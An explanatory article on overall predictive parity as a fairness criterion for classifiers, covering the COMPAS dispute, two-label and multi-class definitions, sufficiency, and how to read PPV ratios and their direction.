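# Overall predictive parity: comparing positive predictive values between groups

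## Predictions, groups and the dispute over COMPAS

Overall predictive parity is a fairness standard for classifiers, which are rules or computer programs that sort people into classes such as "likely to repay a loan" and "unlikely to repay". A classifier meets the standard when each of its labels is equally reliable for every group. If 70 per cent of the men whom a bank's program labels likely to repay do so, then 70 per cent of the women with that label should repay too, and the "unlikely to repay" label should also be right equally often for both sexes. The idea became prominent in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that dispute jump-started the literature on whether algorithms are fair.

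### Scores, thresholds and groups

A classifier uses what a decision-maker knows about a person to guess something the decision-maker doesn't know. This may be a future event, such as whether the person will repay a loan, or a present fact that nobody has checked, such as whether a set of accounts contains fraud. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that classifiers often work in two steps. A formula first reduces a person's details to a single number, the score. Everyone with a score above a threshold then gets one label, and everyone else gets the other. In the chapter's example, the score is the body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. A rule that labels everyone with an index over 30 as at risk of diabetes is a classifier, though not a very accurate one.

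Moving the threshold changes the classifier even though the score stays the same. A higher threshold flags fewer people, so it produces fewer false alarms but misses more true cases. So a claim about a label's reliability holds for one threshold and may fail at another.

The groups compared are usually those that discrimination law protects. In the United States, protected categories include race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. A classifier can treat such groups differently without receiving the protected attribute as an input, because many harmless-looking details each correlate slightly with it. The textbook chapter gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a slight correlation with being female. A full browsing history combines enough of these weak correlations to reveal a good deal about a person's sex. Deleting race or sex from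 the data therefore does not guarantee that a classifier works equally well for everyone, and the only way to find out is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes in each group.

### One table and the rates in it

The comparison starts with a count. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, imagine a lender with two groups of applicants, orange and blue, and suppose that everyone gets a loan. (A real lender never learns what the people it turned away would have done.) For the 60 orange applicants, predictions and outcomes fall out like this:

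| Orange group | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to repay | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Predicted to default | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Repayment is the "positive" class here. "Positive" means the class that the classifier is looking for, whether or not it is desirable, and in criminal justice that class is usually a new offence. The 28 people in the top left cell are true positives, and the 8 beside them are false positives. In the lower row, 12 people are false negatives, because they repaid although they were predicted not to, and 12 are true negatives. A false positive gets a loan applicant money but may keep a defendant in jail, so it helps to check which class a writer calls positive before reading further.

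The blue group has 40 members: 8 true positives, 4 false positives, 12 false negatives and 16 true negatives. These counts give five rates.

| Rate | Out of | Share who | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | everyone | repaid | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | those predicted to repay | repaid | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | those predicted to default | defaulted | 12/24 = 0.50 | 16/28 = 0.57 |
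| True positive rate | those who repaid | had a prediction of repayment | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | those who defaulted | had a prediction of repayment | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

(Garg and colleagues print the two false positive rates the wrong way round in their text; the values here come from their counts.)

The PPV and the true positive rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 28 orange applicants whom the classifier expected to repay and who did. The PPV divides this number by the 36 orange applicants whom the classifier expected to repay, while the true positive rate divides it by the 40 who repaid. If Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, with 1 for the positive class, the PPV is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) and the true positive rate is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), where the bar means "given that".

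A loan officer has only the prediction to go on and can use the PPV to judge how far to trust it. Applicants who would repay are more concerned with the true positive rate, which is the probability that the classifier will correctly predict their repayment. In the example, predictions of repayment are correct more often for orange applicants and predictions of default are correct more often for blue applicants, so the lender's classifier violates predictive parity for both labels. It also correctly predicts repayment for 70 per cent of the orange applicants who would repay, but only 40 per cent of the blue ones.

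### What ProPublica reported and what Northpointe replied

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), computes the scores from 137 questions. The defendant answers some of them, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records. Race is not among the questions. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels them low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

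The score can affect whether someone is jailed and for how long. Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes a Wisconsin case in which a man was convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. After seeing his scores, the judge rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS. States are still introducing broadly similar tools. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reported that on 1 December 2026 Michigan would start piloting a system that assigns prisoners to security levels based partly on predicted violence.

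In May 2016, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. Its reporters had used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and had matched them with court and jail records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor municipal offences. They merged the medium and high labels into "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies are interested in both. The resulting dataset had 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up, most of them Black or white.

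The finding that made the news compared Black and white defendants who had the same outcome. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants had a higher-risk label, against 23.5 per cent of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent of the white defendants had a low-risk label, against 28.0 per cent of the Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

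In its 37-page *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company argued that a judge could read a higher-risk label the same way for Black and white defendants, because about six in ten of those with the label reoffended in either group. It attributed the unequal error rates to the two groups' different score distributions and did not regard them as evidence of bias. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explained that the two sides disagreed because Northpointe was describing predictive values, whereas the reporters had compared true and false positive rates.

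Both sets of figures come out of the same eight counts, which ProPublica published. The positive class is now reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% |
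| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sums up the exchange as "Both were right", and the facts support that. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that any imperfect instrument with equal PPVs must have unequal error rates when the groups' base rates differ, as they do here. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted for its reply to the company, said the system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

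Northpointe also objected to the threshold, arguing that merging medium and high scores inflated the false positives. But the gap between groups widened when ProPublica counted only the high label as a positive prediction. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to have received that label. Using the same data, Chouldechova found that PPVs were close to equal at every cut-off from 4 upwards, while error rates differed markedly across the range.

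These findings are easy to misstate. In its reply, ProPublica wrote that 45 per cent of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23 per cent of white ones. But the 45 per cent is 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. As a share of the 2,174 Black defendants labelled higher-risk, 805 is 37 per cent. The matching figure for white defendants is 349 of 854, or 41 per cent, so the comparison that ProPublica's sentence literally describes is slightly worse for white defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar mistake when it defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait. The false positive rate is a share of the people who lack the trait, and the share the encyclopedia describes is one minus the PPV.

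The claim that COMPAS is "equally predictive" also needs qualifying. The PPVs are 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the COMPAS data and finds that this gap is too large to attribute to chance. Among Black defendants, the departures from parity were concentrated in younger men, for whom the higher-risk label was right more often than it was for white defendants. The gap for the low-risk label is larger and runs in the other direction, as that label was right for 65 per cent of the Black defendants who received it and 71 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe's defence is therefore stronger for the higher-risk label than for the low-risk one, and overall predictive parity covers both.

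Comparing men with women gives a different result again. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of the men with a high score reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the risk that the women posed. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Three families of criteria

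Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing groups, and most belong to one of three families, which the textbook chapter calls independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence requires equal selection rates, so that the same share of each group receives the positive prediction. COMPAS put 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants in the higher-risk class. Separation, the standard ProPublica applied, requires equal error rates, so that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a wrong prediction whatever their group. Sufficiency requires that people with the same label or score have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group.

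Predictive parity falls under the sufficiency criterion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats equal PPVs as one relaxed version of sufficiency and equal false omission rates (one minus the NPV) as another. Northpointe held that these were the two measures to compare between groups for a recidivism score.

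## Defining predictive parity for two classes and for many

Some writers define predictive parity for the positive label alone, while others require each of the two labels to be equally reliable across groups. With more than two classes, an assessor also has to decide which labels to compare and whether the true classes of mislabeled people matter.

### One label or both

Chouldechova defines predictive parity for the positive label only. A risk score satisfies it at a given threshold if people above the threshold reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. If G stands for the group, and a and b are any two groups, the condition is:

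P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

In words, the two groups have the same PPV. Garg and colleagues use this definition, as do Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), who study the most accurate classifiers that satisfy it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives "outcome test" as another name for it. The guide adds that groups with equal PPVs have equal false discovery rates, which follows because the false discovery rate is one minus the PPV.

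The stricter definition adds a condition on the negative label:

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = a) = P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0, G = b)

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, uses "overall predictive parity" to mean that the groups have equal negative predictive values (NPV) as well as equal positive predictive values (PPV).

Mayson's article gives an example that meets one definition but not the other. A program predicts whether arrestees will be arrested again, for ten people in a grey group and ten in a black group (the colours of the figures in a diagram). It predicts rearrest for four grey members, of whom two are rearrested, and for two black members, of whom one is rearrested. The PPV is 50 per cent in both groups, so the program meets Chouldechova's definition. But among those predicted not to be rearrested, the prediction is correct for five of the six grey members (83 per cent) and seven of the eight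 black members (88 per cent), so the program does not meet Mayson's definition.

A weakness of the one-label definition is that the result depends on which class the assessor calls positive. If "positive" meant staying free of arrest in the same example, the PPVs would be 83 and 88 per cent and the same predictions would fail the definition. The two-label definition gives the same answer either way, because swapping the classes only swaps the PPV with the NPV.

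Whether the negative label matters depends on what people do with it. In the hiring example in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022), equal PPVs mean that the men and women a firm hires are equally likely to be skilled, and equal NPVs mean that those it turns away are equally likely to be unskilled. If the PPVs differ, the firm has a reason to keep distinguishing between the sexes after hiring them, for instance when it decides on promotions. In the COMPAS case the negative label mattered because a low-risk score could help a defendant go home before trial. ProPublica's counts show that this label was right less often for Black defendants than for white ones, although Mayson writes in a footnote that the program's predictions were right equally often for both races in both the low-risk and high-risk classes.

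Adding the second condition also restricts the share of each group that can receive the positive label. A group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its false omission rate (1 − NPV), weighted by the share of the group that receives each label. If the PPV and the NPV are both 0.70 in every group, then 50 per cent of a group with a base rate of 50 per cent must receive the positive label, but only 25 per cent of a group with a base rate of 40 per cent.

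The one-label definition is less restrictive. With the same base rates as before and 100 people in each group, a classifier could give the positive label to 30 people in each group and be right about 21 of them, making both the PPVs and the selection rates equal. The NPVs would still differ, at 59 per cent in one group and 73 per cent in the other. Garg and colleagues show algebraically that equal PPVs can coexist with equal selection rates when base rates differ, but that this is in general impossible if the NPVs must also be equal.

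A practical argument for the weaker definition is that, as Garg and colleagues note, a lender that turns applicants away can observe its PPV but not its NPV. This explains why an assessor might report only the PPV, but it doesn't show that the refusals were equally reliable across groups.

### The names in use

Writers use "predictive parity" for different conditions. Patty and Penn call equal PPVs "positive predictive parity" and equal NPVs "negative predictive parity", and use "predictive parity" only when both hold. Their "predictive parity" is Mayson's "overall predictive parity", and it is stronger than Chouldechova's "predictive parity". *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) also uses "predictive parity" for a condition on every decision, on the grounds that people who receive the same decision should be equally deserving. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*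 (2022) also defines it over both labels, and lists "calibration", "test fairness" and "no disparate mistreatment" as synonyms.

Garg and colleagues report that Berk and colleagues call the two-label condition "conditional use accuracy equality". The name is clumsy but hard to misread, because "use accuracy" refers to how often a prediction is right when somebody relies on it.

The synonyms that mention calibration are more likely to mislead. Mayson gives "calibration within groups" as another name for overall predictive parity, but calibration is a condition on scores. It compares people with the same score, whereas a label such as "high risk" usually covers people with several scores. Garg and colleagues point out that equal outcome rates at each score amount to equal PPVs and NPVs if the score has only two values and serves as the prediction. Even then, calibration within groups is a different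 condition, because it also requires the outcome rate to match the score.

Below, "predictive parity" means equal PPVs for the positive class, and "overall predictive parity" means equal PPVs for every class.

### Any number of classes

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A hospital may sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and each of these labels has its own PPV: the share of patients labelled urgent who are urgent, and so on. Overall predictive parity requires that, for every class k and every pair of groups a and b:

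P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = b)

With two classes, this is Mayson's definition. Setting k to 1 gives equal PPVs, and setting k to 0 gives equal NPVs, because the NPV is the PPV of the negative class.

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) state the condition in this form in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* and call it "multi-class predictive parity". They note that with two classes it is stricter than the usual definition, and conclude that it does not generalise that definition. This is correct if the usual definition is Chouldechova's, but the condition does generalise Mayson's definition, which they do not discuss.

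Grazioso and colleagues present the formula as new and write that, as far as they know, the literature had covered sufficiency only for two classes. But an earlier paper, *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), includes the same equation, for any number of groups, in a table of definitions, except that k runs over a set of "advantaged labels", such as approval of a loan. If the set contains every label, the two definitions are identical. Grazioso and colleagues themselves also describe a many-class measure, proposed by Purificato and colleagues in 2024, and class it under sufficiency.

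The table's caption cites *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet, 2022), which extends other criteria to many classes but not predictive parity. The many-class equation therefore seems to go back at least to Vadlamani and colleagues, but not to Rouzot and colleagues. Neither Vadlamani and colleagues nor Grazioso and colleagues call it "overall predictive parity" or define it as a ratio of PPVs.

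The number of groups matters as well as the number of classes. Rouzot et al. compare one protected group with everyone else, which can hide differences within the rest. Vadlamani et al. and Grazioso et al. compare every pair of groups. Both also consider combinations of attributes, so two sexes and two regions make four groups. A classifier can have equal PPVs for men and women, and equal PPVs for the two regions, while its PPV is much lower for women from one region.

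### Three credit decisions

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three classes: those who can repay a large loan, those who can repay only a small one, and those who can repay neither. The corresponding decisions are a large loan, a small loan and a refusal. Someone later finds out which class each applicant actually belonged to. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each.

| Decision | Number in each group | Correct in A | Correct in B | PPV in A | PPV in B |
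|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 40 | 36 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Small loan | 40 | 24 | 28 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 76 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The lender fails overall predictive parity because only one of its three decisions, refusal, has the same PPV in both groups. A decision to grant a large loan is right more often in group A, and a decision to grant a small loan is right more often in group B.

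A gap in PPVs may partly reflect a difference in base rates, so Vadlamani and colleagues define a "predictive parity proxy" that subtracts each group's base rate from its PPV before comparing the groups. They designed it for classifiers that return a set of possible classes, but it works in the same way for single labels. If 50 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B can repay a large loan, the result for large loans is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 in group A and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 in group B. The proxy shows no gap, because the lender's decision raises the probability of repayment by the same amount in both groups. But a large loan is twice as likely to be a mistake in group B (20 per cent) as in group A (10 per cent), so the proxy cannot replace overall predictive parity.

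### What sufficiency adds

The refusals in the example have the same PPV, but that doesn't make them equivalent. Four of the 20 refusals in each group are wrong, so the PPV is 0.80 in both. It would still be 0.80 if the four applicants wrongly refused in group A could have repaid a small loan and the four in group B a large one, because PPV measures only how often a refusal is right.

Sufficiency is sensitive to this difference. It requires that, for every predicted class k and every true class j:

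P(Y = j | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = j | Ŷ = k, G = b)

Overall predictive parity covers only the cases where j and k are the same. In the example, the probability that a refused applicant could have repaid a large loan is zero in group A and 0.20 in group B, so the lender violates sufficiency. It would still violate sufficiency if it closed the gaps for large and small loans and achieved overall predictive parity. A second lender who knew only that the first had refused somebody could learn more about that person's finances by asking which group they belonged to, and sufficiency rules that out.

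With two classes, overall predictive parity and sufficiency are equivalent. Anyone given the wrong label must belong to the other class, so if the correct share for each label is equal in the two groups, the wrong share is too. With K classes, the people given a particular label may belong to any of K true classes, whose shares add up to one, so K − 1 shares are free to vary. For two groups, sufficiency therefore imposes K(K − 1) separate equalities, while overall predictive parity imposes K. Both numbers are two with two classes, but they are six and three with three classes, and 90 and ten with ten.

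Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is weaker than sufficiency. They defend it by arguing that decision-makers mostly want to know whether a prediction is correct, for instance whether a patient is sick or a lender can safely approve a loan. This is reasonable if all the mistakes possible under a given label are about equally serious. It is less convincing when the classes are ordered. A hospital label of "routine" may be wrong because the patient needed attention that afternoon, or because the patient needed it at once. If two groups have the same PPV, a group whose mistakes are mostly of the second kind is worse off. Where such differences matter, an assessor should compare the wrong predictions class by class as well as the PPVs.

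### Restricting the comparison to some classes

Overall predictive parity treats every class alike, although some labels affect people far more than others. Rouzot and colleagues therefore apply a fairness criterion only to "sensitive labels", meaning outcomes with a great impact on people's lives. They argue that constraining the other classes is not always necessary and can make a classifier perform worse. In one demonstration, they sort customers into four market segments and treat only one as sensitive. Their classifier must detect true members of that segment at nearly the same rate among women as among other customers.

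That demonstration uses equality of true positive rates, but the restriction works equally well for PPVs. An assessor chooses a set of classes and requires the equation for overall predictive parity to hold for each k in the set. The competing definitions then become cases of one formula. With two classes, a set that contains only the positive class gives Chouldechova's definition, and a set that contains both gives Mayson's. Leaving a class out of the comparison is different from merging it with another before measuring, because merging changes the classes themselves.

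The choice of sensitive classes can determine whether a lender passes. In the credit example, a lender who treated refusal as the only sensitive class would pass with no gap, but would fail by ten percentage points if large loans were also included. An assessor should therefore choose the classes based on their consequences for applicants, before seeing the PPVs.

The terms "sensitive" and "advantaged" can also pick out different labels. Vadlamani and colleagues use "advantaged" for desirable labels, such as approval in their loan example. This excludes refusals, even though a mistaken refusal denies a loan to an applicant who could have repaid it. Rouzot and colleagues' description of sensitive labels emphasizes impact, so there is a good case for including refusals under it.

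### Sums and averages

Grazioso and colleagues report that Purificato and colleagues reduce the PPVs to one number for each group by adding them up across all classes, and require the totals to be equal. Differences in opposite directions can then cancel out. In the credit example, the total is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.30 in group A and 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.80 = 2.30 in group B. The lender passes even though its PPV is higher for group A in large loans and for group B in small ones. Averaging the PPVs has the same problem, since the average is 0.77 in both groups.

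Cancellation also occurs in real data. For COMPAS, the PPV and the NPV add up to 1.28 for Black defendants and 1.30 for white defendants. These totals differ by only about two percentage points because the PPVs differ by four and the NPVs by six in the opposite direction. Equal totals are therefore necessary for overall predictive parity but not sufficient. The sum also gives every class the same weight, so a label that five people receive counts as much as one that 500 receive.

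Grazioso and colleagues object that the sum loses information, and they recommend comparing the classes separately. Their summary figure is the largest gap for any class between any two groups, which is 0.10 in the credit example. Gaps cannot cancel out in this figure, but it doesn't show which class has that gap or which group has the lower PPV. It should therefore accompany the separate PPVs.

Weighting the PPVs by how often the lender makes each decision may look like an improvement, but it produces a different quantity altogether. Multiplying the share of a group that receives label k by the PPV for k gives the share of the group that both receives label k and belongs to class k:

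P(Ŷ = k | G = a) × P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = k and Ŷ = k | G = a)

Adding this up over all the classes gives the group's accuracy, P(Y = Ŷ | G = a), which is the share of the group for whom the prediction is right. In the credit example, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76 for group A and 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76 for group B. The lender is equally accurate for both groups but fails overall predictive parity.

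Purificato and colleagues call their sum of PPVs "overall accuracy equality", but Mayson reports that Berk and colleagues use the same phrase for equal accuracy.

Overall predictive parity also does not guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose that in both groups the lender's PPVs were 0.90 for large loans, 0.60 for small loans and 0.80 for refusals, but that group B received 20 large loans, 60 small loans and 20 refusals, while group A's decisions stayed as they were. The lender would be right about 70 applicants in group B and 76 in group A, because group B would receive more small loans, the decision with the lowest PPV in both groups.

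## Turning the values into a ratio and reading its direction

Dividing one group's PPV by the other's gives a single number for each label, the PPV ratio. If A is the reference group and B is the group thought to be disadvantaged, the ratio for class k is:

R(k) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = B) / P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = A)

A ratio of 1 means the label is equally reliable for both groups. If the ratio is below 1, the label is right less often for group B, and if it is above 1, less often for group A. A classifier meets overall predictive parity if the ratio is 1 for every class. With more than two groups, each group other than A has its own set of ratios.

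Dividing the values is simple, but interpreting the ratio takes more care because a label that is right less often for a group doesn't always harm that group.

### One ratio per class, or one for all

The lender with three credit decisions had the following PPVs. Suppose that group B is the one thought to be disadvantaged.

| Decision | PPV in A | PPV in B | Difference (B − A) | Ratio (B ÷ A) | Smaller of ratio and inverse |
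|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Small loan | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean of the three ratios is 1.02, although the lender is close to parity only for refusals. The gaps for large and small loans run in opposite directions and nearly cancel, as they did in the sum of PPVs, so the mean alone would mislead a reader. The mean can also change which group seems to have the higher PPV, depending on the order of division. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25 whichever group's PPV is the numerator, so that group's PPV seems higher. Averaging the logarithms avoids this problem, but the 0.5 and the 2 then cancel completely.

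Folding the ratio, which means taking the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, can stop the cancelling because every departure from parity then falls below 1. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure of this kind for AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random true member of a class above a random non-member. The measure is 1 minus the lower group's AUC divided by the higher group's.

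An assessor who wants one figure for the whole classifier can report the lowest folded ratio, which here is 0.86, for small loans. The lowest unfolded ratio is 0.89, for large loans, so reporting it instead would miss the larger proportional gap in small loans. The assessor should name the class with either figure.

A folded ratio of 0.86 doesn't show which group has the lower PPV, and neither does an absolute difference. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) defines its predictive parity measure as the absolute difference between two PPVs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its example, predictions that a student will pass are right for 32 of 36 students in one group and 38 of 43 in the other, so the measure is 0.005. It would still be 0.005 if the two groups' results were swapped.

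Fong and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the disadvantaged group in a column beside each folded value. In one of their experiments, group a started with an AUC of 0.51 and group b with 0.58. After the classifier received one more piece of information about each person, group a had 0.68 and group b had 0.63. The folded measure fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but only the added column shows that the disadvantage had moved from group a to group b.

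### Checks that look in one direction

An unfolded ratio of 1.17 shows that the label is less reliable for the reference group. A check that only requires a ratio of at least 0.80 will pass this value, and would also pass 1.7. A one-sided statistical test for a lower PPV in group B will not flag either ratio.

Ratios above 1 are common enough to matter, particularly after someone has tried to correct a disparity. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested several corrections on credit and income data. Before correction, one model that predicted income class had a true positive rate for women that was 0.93 times its rate for men. Resampling the training data near the decision boundary raised that ratio to 1.77. It also raised the ratio of selection rates from 0.32 to 1.12. Cavus and Yardimci accept only ratios between 0.80 and 1.25, so the selection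 rates passed and the true positive rates failed. The example doesn't use PPV, but a lower limit alone would also miss a PPV ratio that is too high.

The same study also includes a one-directional measure that compares how much rejected applicants in each group would have to change to win approval. It equals zero whenever the unprivileged group would have to change less, so a zero can mean either parity or a gap of any size against the privileged group.

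### What the label does to people

A "high risk" label imposes a burden. If its PPV is lower for group B, a larger share of the people flagged in group B are flagged wrongly. For example, women with a high COMPAS score reoffended less often than men with a high score. With men as the reference group, the PPV ratio is 0.78, so a high score was wrong more often for women.

When a positive label grants a benefit, a higher PPV for one group may be a sign that the group was held to a stricter standard. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 applicants with a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan and 100 with a 70 per cent chance. A lender approves all 200 applicants from group A, but only the safer 100 from group B. On average, 80 per cent of the approved borrowers in group A repay and 90 per cent of those in group B, so the ratio of group B's PPV to group A's is 1.13. Group B's PPV is higher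 because the lender refused its 100 riskier applicants but approved equally risky applicants from group A.

Predictive parity is also called the outcome test because it evaluates a decision-maker by the later outcomes of the people who received the decision. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* classes it as an "ex post" notion of fairness, meaning one assessed after the outcomes are known.

A high PPV is a reason to examine the lender's standard, but it doesn't prove that the standard differed, because a single threshold for everyone can also produce unequal PPVs. A low PPV among approvals can be both good and bad for the group. In the credit example, group B may have had easier access to large loans, but more of its borrowers were left with a debt they couldn't handle.

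| What the label does | Ratio below 1 | Ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes a burden ("high risk", refusal) | A larger share of group B's labelled members bear the burden wrongly | A larger share of group A's labelled members bear it wrongly |
| Grants a benefit (approval, release) | Group B may have faced a laxer standard | Group B may have faced a stricter standard |

Ratios on opposite sides of 1 can therefore point the same way. With white defendants as the reference group, ProPublica's counts give COMPAS a ratio of 1.07 for the higher-risk label and 0.91 for the low-risk label. The 1.07 means that, among defendants with the higher-risk label, white defendants were wrongly flagged slightly more often than Black defendants. The low-risk label is a benefit, so the 0.91 suggests, if anything, a laxer standard for Black defendants. Neither ratio indicates a disparity against Black defendants,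 although ProPublica found one when it compared error rates.

Some labels are neither a plain burden nor a plain benefit. A small loan, for example, is better than a refusal and worse than a large loan. The lender's small-loan decisions were wrong for 16 of 40 people in group A and 12 of 40 in group B, so the PPVs are 0.60 and 0.70, and the ratio of B's to A's is 1.17. The ratio is the same whether the 16 people in group A could have repaid a large loan, which means the lender offered them too little, or could have repaid nothing, which means it lent them too much. This is another reason to compare the wrong predictions class by class.

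### Two meanings of "reverse discrimination"

Writers on fairness measures use "reverse discrimination" in two ways. The term is contested, partly because it implies that discrimination has a normal direction.

In one use, "reverse discrimination" describes a value past the parity value. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists the values that various measures take when one group gets all the favourable decisions. The ratio of favourable decisions is 0 if the protected group gets none of them and infinite if it gets all of them, an extreme Žliobaitė calls "reverse discrimination". The corresponding PPV ratios are those above 1, but as the outcome test shows, a PPV ratio above 1 can also be a sign of unfairness to group B.

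The other use concerns what a criterion requires. In a table of fairness criteria, Fong and colleagues write that overall predictive parity "avoids reverse-discrimination". They contrast it with equal selection rates, which a firm can achieve by selecting the same percentage of every group "regardless of justification". If the groups' base rates differ, a flawless predictor would select them at different rates, but it would still meet overall predictive parity because its PPV would be 1 for every group. Overall predictive parity therefore never requires a decision-maker to give up correct predictions for the sake of equality.

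That argument is sound for perfect predictors but weaker for real ones. A lender with an imperfect classifier might equalise its PPVs by refusing people in one group whom it would have approved had they been in the other. The argument also isn't specific to predictive parity, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds too, and Fong and colleagues credit equalised odds with the same advantage. Nor does it help determine whether a particular classifier's PPV ratio is above or below 1.

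### A finding of disparity against white people

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) reports "reverse discrimination", meaning a measured disparity. Joshi trained four algorithms on data from the US National Institute of Justice to predict who would return to prison. Joshi used cross-validation, dividing the data into 250 parts and testing each algorithm on every part in turn after training it on the others. Joshi then used a t-test to compare the average PPVs of Black and white people across the 250 parts. The paper's text gives the number of people as 250,000, but its tables add up to 25,750, or 103 in each part.

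Joshi treated staying out of prison as the positive class, so a positive label is a benefit. Joshi therefore tested for unfairness to Black people by checking whether their PPV was higher, as the outcome test would suggest. This one-sided test found no such unfairness, with a p-value of 1 for all four algorithms, because white people predicted to stay out of prison did so more often than Black people with the same prediction. Joshi concluded that by this measure the algorithms were unfair to white people but not to Black people.

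With white people as the reference group, this disparity against them appears as a PPV ratio below 1. An assessor who assumed that only ratios above 1 show a disparity against the reference group would read the result backwards.

Joshi also tested both labels together. The gaps below are the white value minus the Black value, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Gap when predicted to stay out | Gap when predicted to return | Joshi's verdict on both labels |
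|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +5.0 | −0.4 | No violation |
| Linear discriminant analysis | +2.8 | +1.3 | Violation |
| Random forest | +1.2 | +1.8 | Violation |
| Gradient boosting | +1.2 | +0.8 | Violation |

Logistic regression has by far the largest gap in the table and is the only algorithm to pass. It passes because both of its gaps lie in directions that the one-sided tests don't check, whereas a two-sided test would have failed it.

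For the other three algorithms, both predictions were correct more often for white people. Joshi reads the gap for predictions of staying out as unfair to white people and the gap for predictions of return as unfair to Black people. These readings can be consistent because a prediction of staying out is a benefit and a prediction of return is a burden. A higher PPV for a benefit may mean that the group was held to a stricter standard, while a lower PPV for a burden means more false alarms.

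All of this depends on which label the figures belong to, and the study is inconsistent about this. Joshi codes staying out as 0 and gives the formula for predictive parity as P(y = 0 | ŷ = 0), the share of people predicted to stay out who did. But the sentence that introduces the formula describes people predicted to be in the negative class, which would make it the share of people predicted to return who stayed out, an error rate. Later, the test of both labels lists the same four gaps under P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1), which refers to people predicted to return, and lists different figures under P(y = 0 | ŷ = 0).

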